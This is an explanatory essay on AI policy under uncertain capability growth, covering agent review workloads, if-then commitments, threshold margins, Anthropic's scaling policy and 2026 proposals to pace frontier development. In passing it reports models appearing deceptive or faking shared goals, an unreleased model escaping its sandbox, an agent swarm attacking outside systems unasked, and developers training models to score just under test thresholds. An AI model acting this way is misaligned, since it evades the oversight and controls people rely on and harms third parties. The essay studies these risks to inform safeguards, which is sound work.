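Agents can produce changes faster than people can read them, and coding is only part of the work behind a release. Suppose coding takes up 36% of the clinic team's work on each release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast without speeding up anything else. The team could then produce only about 30% more releases. OpenAI expects a similar pattern in its own research, with the tasks hardest to automate taking up more and more of people's time.

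Asking people to approve everything isn't a solution. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most requests are probably safe, but Anthropic suggests that approval can become a habit. Auto mode lets the agent proceed without asking about every step, and Anthropic says it did at least as well as manual review on every measure tested. It also says that auto mode users on its business plans shipped about 25% more changes. Anthropic benefits when its agents run longer, and the people who turned auto mode on may already have been more productive, so a team should test auto mode on its own work.

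It makes more sense to save people's attention for actions they can't undo. In Anthropic's autonomy study, only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the clinic team's agents were similar, a programmer would get eight requests for every 1,000 actions and could think about each one.

For ordinary changes, how much review is worthwhile depends on how long a mistake takes to find and fix. Suppose the clinic team's agents produce 160 changes a day and each takes 20 minutes to review. Reviewing them all would take 53 hours a day, the full working time of nearly seven of the team's eight programmers. If 120 of the changes are low-risk and the team reviews a random third of those, it saves about 27 hours a day. If 5% of the low-risk changes are faulty, about four faults a day get through unreviewed. Skipping those reviews saves time overall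 only if each fault takes less than about 6.7 hours to find and fix.

This calculation assumes that reviewers catch every fault in the changes they check, which is unlikely. The team can estimate how often they miss one by occasionally inserting a change with a known fault, with a safeguard to stop it reaching the clinics. If reviewers miss many of these faults, the team needs better automatic checks or fewer changes per reviewer before its agents take on longer jobs, regardless of the latest model's scores.

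## How should AI developers and governments set rules when the trend is uncertain?

AI developers and governments also have to plan around uncertain growth, but their mistakes can harm people who had no part in the decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks, and about which safeguards work, arrives slowly. Policymakers who act early may hold back useful technology or lock in rules that don't work. If they wait for good evidence, they may intervene too late, as the law firm Wiggin notes in its summary of the report.

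In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that political institutions move far more slowly than AI. Over the 18 months a bill might take to pass, time horizons would grow 32-fold if they doubled every 3.6 months, and about sixfold if they doubled every seven months. A law that sets a fixed capability threshold could therefore be out of date before it takes effect. It may be better for the law to specify how a regulator should set the threshold, and let the regulator change it.

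### Dates, forecasts and measured capability

The simplest kind of rule takes effect on a fixed date. For example, European product-liability rules that cover AI start on 9 December 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). A fixed date gives companies time to prepare, but it stays the same whether models stall or improve tenfold.

A government could instead require safeguards once forecasters expect a dangerous capability within a year. This would leave more time to act, but the government would have to choose whose forecast to use, and even forecasts from within the AI Futures Project differ by about two years. Companies would also have a financial reason to favour forecasters who expect slow progress.

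Some rules use training compute as a stand-in for capability. A draft bill that circulated in Congress in October treated models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations) as frontier models. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, said Anthropic had written the bill, and he warned that it would eventually cover much smaller start-ups (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). His warning has merit, because more companies will cross any fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper. A fixed threshold also misses a growing number of capable models as training methods improve. If methods become 1.9 times as efficient each year, the rate that Patel and Han estimated from small models, then after three years a model just under the threshold could match one that would need almost seven times as much compute with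 today's methods.

Rules based on measured capability avoid both problems, since they apply when a model can do something dangerous, regardless of the date or how much compute it took. They work only if tests detect the ability in time.

### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky describes one form of capability rule in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has capability X, its developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay deployment or further development if they aren't ready. For example, if X is the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, Y might include filters that stop users from getting that help and security that stops thieves from copying the model.

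People who disagree about the trend can still agree on such a commitment. Someone who thinks dangerous models are decades away expects it to be almost no burden, while someone who expects them next year gets a promise that safeguards will come first. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) suggests six capabilities that could justify such commitments. He now helps design Anthropic's own commitments, according to his Harvard profile.

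A weak test does more harm when a developer uses it to decide on safeguards than when a company uses it to plan its roadmap. Poor tests will usually make a company move too slowly if it waits for proof that agents are reliable, but they will make a developer add safeguards too late if it waits for proof that a model is dangerous.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a LessWrong post, makes a different objection. A list of pause triggers written in 2020 might have included AI that appears deceptive or pretends to share its developers' goals. Models have since done these things, or come close, and no company has stopped for that reason. The post concludes that developers should pause now, as they would have promised to do. But deception in an experiment can be a warning sign without making a model dangerous, so it isn't obvious that a careful commitment written in 2020 would have required a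 pause. The post is more convincing as a warning that people can reinterpret vague triggers once they become inconvenient, which is harder to do with a test that has a pass mark.

### How early should a threshold trigger?

A developer that tests its models every six months may find that one has passed the level of concern since the last test. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon grows about 3.2-fold between tests, and at one every seven months it grows about 1.8-fold. The threshold therefore has to be at least that far below the level of concern. It should be lower still if the safeguards take time to install or the test may underestimate the model:

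threshold = L / (m × 2^((T + R)/d))

Here L is the level of concern, T is the time between tests, R is the time needed to install safeguards, d is the doubling time and m is the factor by which the test might underestimate the horizon. The table sets L to 167 hours, or a month of human work.

| What the margin allows for | Threshold if horizons double every 3.6 months | Threshold if they double every 7 months |
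|---|---|---|
| Six months between tests | 53 hours | 92 hours |
| Also three months to install safeguards | 30 hours | 68 hours |
| Also a twofold underestimate | 15 hours | 34 hours |

The 27 hours that METR reported in November 2026 is above the threshold for fast growth but below the one for slow growth when the full margin is applied. Regulators who agree on the danger could therefore disagree about whether to act today only because they expect different growth rates.

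Suppose a regulator has to choose between the 30-hour and 68-hour thresholds. If it picks 30 hours and growth is slow, safeguards will be ready at least eight and a half months before anyone needs them. If it picks 68 hours and growth is fast, there could be more than four months without safeguards. If both growth rates are equally likely, 30 hours is the better choice as long as a month without needed safeguards does more than about twice as much harm as a month of unnecessary ones. That condition seems easy to meet for a risk such as biological weapons, but it might not be for a rule about misleading advertising.

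More frequent testing narrows the margin. Testing monthly, while still allowing three months to install safeguards, would raise the fast-growth threshold from 30 hours to 77. Fewer models would then trigger safeguards they don't need, so developers have a commercial reason to pay for better testing.

A fixed schedule is also a crude way to decide when to test, because capability often jumps with a new model, as it seemed to with Claude Opus 4.6. Developers should test every new model before their staff rely on it, and repeat the tests during long training runs.

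A time horizon is only an example here, since a model that can't finish a long software project could still give dangerous advice about biology in minutes. A real rule should name the dangerous ability and measure it directly, but the same margin applies to any ability that grows steadily.

### Saturated tests and unreleased models

Saturated tests make it hard to show that a model is still below a threshold. Regulators could not have enforced a 30-hour limit well with METR's tests in May 2026, which were unreliable above 16 hours. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from far below 30 hours to far above it. Opus 4.6 would therefore have been exempt if a rule required safeguards only for models proven to be above the limit, but covered if the rule applied to every model not proven to be below it.

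When tests are this imprecise, the burden of proof can matter more than where the threshold is set. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks, allowed it to deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from a threshold. That is the right standard, but outsiders can check whether a model meets it only if "sufficiently far" is defined numerically.

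Tests of public models also miss the most capable models, which companies use internally first. If a company uses a model for three months before anyone outside tests it, horizons can grow 1.8-fold in that time at the current rate, so the margin should cover those months too. A model can also cause harm before its release, so a test just before release can come too late. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

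### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns how fast AI is improving rather than what a single model can do. Anthropic says a model crosses it if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the overall rate of progress or the productivity of researchers, and the company clarified the wording in version 3.1.

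Under Cotra's starting assumptions, doubling researchers' productivity would raise the overall pace of progress by only about 21%. The threshold is progress at twice the earlier rate, which is much harder to reach than doubled productivity.

The rate of progress is also harder to measure than the level of capability. One good test can show what a model can do, but showing that progress has sped up takes several models and many months. METR's range for Anthropic's speed-up, for example, includes values well below the threshold and well above it. If the pace doubles and the company needs six months to confirm it, a year's worth of progress at the old rate will have happened by then.

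*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0*, an unsigned course summary, quotes Anthropic as saying in February that confidently ruling out the threshold "is becoming difficult". Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that by November the company had said it met the threshold. Anthropic was right not to wait for a precise measurement, since it was unlikely to get one.

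Anthropic doesn't have to stop when it crosses the threshold, but the course summary says it must publish a case that identifies the risks of misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) and explains how the company will reduce them. Under the policy, Anthropic also publishes risk reports, with some details removed, and aims to have outsiders review them.

Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, which replaced it on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment and separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry (Anthropic, 2026). According to the course summary, SaferAI, an organisation that rates such policies, lowered the policy's score from 2.2 to 1.9.

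A reasonable argument for the change is that a company that stops while its competitors carry on may lose its influence without making the world much safer. But the delay gives an if-then commitment its force, and a company that can remove it as the threshold gets closer offers outsiders little protection. Anthropic has since delayed a model voluntarily, which shows that it can slow down when it chooses to, but nobody outside the company can plan on it doing so again.

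### Testing rules against four scenarios

A government that doesn't know which growth rate is right can check how a rule would perform under several. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has set out four scenarios in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or speeds up until 2030. The table gives each scenario an illustrative doubling time and starts from the 27-hour horizon reported in November 2026. It compares a law that takes effect in January 2028 with two versions of a rule that triggers at 30 hours and allows three months to install safeguards. Each entry compares when safeguards would be ready with when the horizon would reach 167 hours, assuming the worst timing for the tests.

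| Scenario | Horizon reaches 167 hours | Law starting January 2028 | 30-hour trigger, tests every six months | 30-hour trigger, monthly tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Never | Unnecessary | Never triggers | Never triggers |
| Slows (7 months) | After 18 months | 5 months early | 8 months early | 13 months early |
| Continues (3.6 months) | After 9.5 months | 4 months late | About on time | 5 months early |
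| Speeds up (1.8 months) | After 4.7 months | 9 months late | 4.5 months late | 2 weeks early |

The fixed date performs badly in every scenario except slower progress. The capability rule performs adequately in three of the four scenarios when tests are six months apart, and in all four when they are monthly, though some safeguards come very early if progress slows. Governments could reduce the cost of early safeguards by starting with cheap measures, such as reporting and security checks, and adding expensive ones at a higher threshold.

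The exercise also shows which preparations are useful in every scenario. Before any trigger can work, a government needs trained testers, access to unreleased models and the legal power to act. Putting these in place takes longer than four months, so the work can't wait until the trigger is met.

### Proposals to pace development

Several proposals in 2026 went beyond safeguards and aimed to control how quickly capability grows. In an open letter in July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as controlling when AI above a given level of capability gets built.

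In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for a slowdown because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without being asked. He feared that a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He argued that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones available then. Today's models are capable enough to learn from, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

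In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, summarises them:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would test models, and the government could block a release or a training run.
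- Outside evaluators would work inside companies with access like an employee's, as bank supervisors do.
- Companies would wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
- An agency would block models that passed capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

The last principle is a legally binding if-then commitment. Parekh notes that Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute because it rewards companies for making models safer.

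Anthropic has started a version of the waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its defences against misuse.

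To estimate the most that a waiting period could slow progress, suppose a company trains a new frontier model every four months and all progress stops during each wait. A 14-day wait would lengthen the doubling time from 3.6 months to about 4.0, a 60-day wait to 5.4 and a 90-day wait to 6.3. The real effect would be much smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. Even if all progress did stop during a 90-day wait, growth would still be slightly faster than the average for 2019 to 2025. A waiting period would mainly prevent a sudden acceleration, which is the purpose Amodei gives for it.

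OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and for developers to demonstrate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Parekh observes that the proposal names no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement. Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh, but without an enforcer OpenAI could revise the limits as easily as Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

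### Too little or too much?

People who want AI development to stop think these plans are far too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compares the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver needs to stop, not just slow down a little. He supposes that catastrophic capability is six model generations away, in which case a 14-day wait for each generation would add only 12 weeks. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports parts of the plan but calls Anthropic's safety standard "woefully inadequate".

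Amodei says a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states could build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of China. If that is right, a pause by the United States alone could use up the lead within a year. Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to learn from and fewer advances to steal. The lead would then last longer, though probably not indefinitely.

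The underlying disagreement is about whether developers can make models safe while continuing to improve them. If they can, a pause gives up large benefits for a modest gain in safety, but if they can't, a 90-day wait only postpones the harm. An if-then law could serve both sides if it required a real halt whenever safeguards fell short, because the halt would last as long as the safety problem did.

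Other critics think the plans would do too much, or would benefit the wrong people. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. He prefers product liability, under which companies pay for the harm they cause. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he says fear of AI "is becoming a panic". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition can make AI more dangerous but doubts that Amodei should set the pace, since his company is winning the race. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

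The charge of regulatory capture is serious because leading companies can easily afford evaluators and lawyers, and a slower race helps whoever is ahead. But some of the plan's details weaken that charge. The plan applies only to companies at or near the frontier, lets states pass stricter laws, and would not shield companies from lawsuits just because they complied. A regulator could reduce the remaining risk of capture by writing its own tests and regularly checking that the thresholds don't catch small companies with ordinary models.

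Liability alone is poorly suited to the largest risks, because it gives companies a reason to be careful only up to the amount they can pay, and courts can award damages only after the harm has happened. It works better for the many smaller harms that no regulator will anticipate, so Amodei's position that the law should include both liability and regulation seems right.

According to *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026), a more basic problem is that nobody has agreed on what pacing means in practice. Leicht expects governments to attempt it anyway, perhaps after an incident, and fears they will use a badly designed mechanism if no one has prepared a better one.

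### How rules could change the trend

Every forecast of time horizons assumes something about these rules. If Anthropic's six-week delay delayed the whole frontier, the longest horizon on any later date would be about 23% shorter than without it, but the doubling time would return to normal. A waiting period after every model would lengthen the doubling time, and a law that blocked unsafe training runs could stop growth for a while.

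Some rules would change only what the public can see. If companies respond by keeping new models for internal use, METR's chart of public models will flatten even though capability is still rising. A planner could mistake the flattening for a technical limit, then be surprised when a company releases several months of progress at once. Regulators could prevent this mistake by publishing test results for unreleased models, without the details that would help competitors or attackers.

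Companies will also respond to the thresholds. A developer might rush to finish a training run before a law takes effect, or train a model to score just below the limit on the official test without making it less capable at anything else. But if the threshold rewards safety, developers have a reason to move researchers from capability to safeguards. According to Constantin, Anthropic is already moving more than 100 technical staff to safeguards work, which may slow its progress more than a 14-day wait does.
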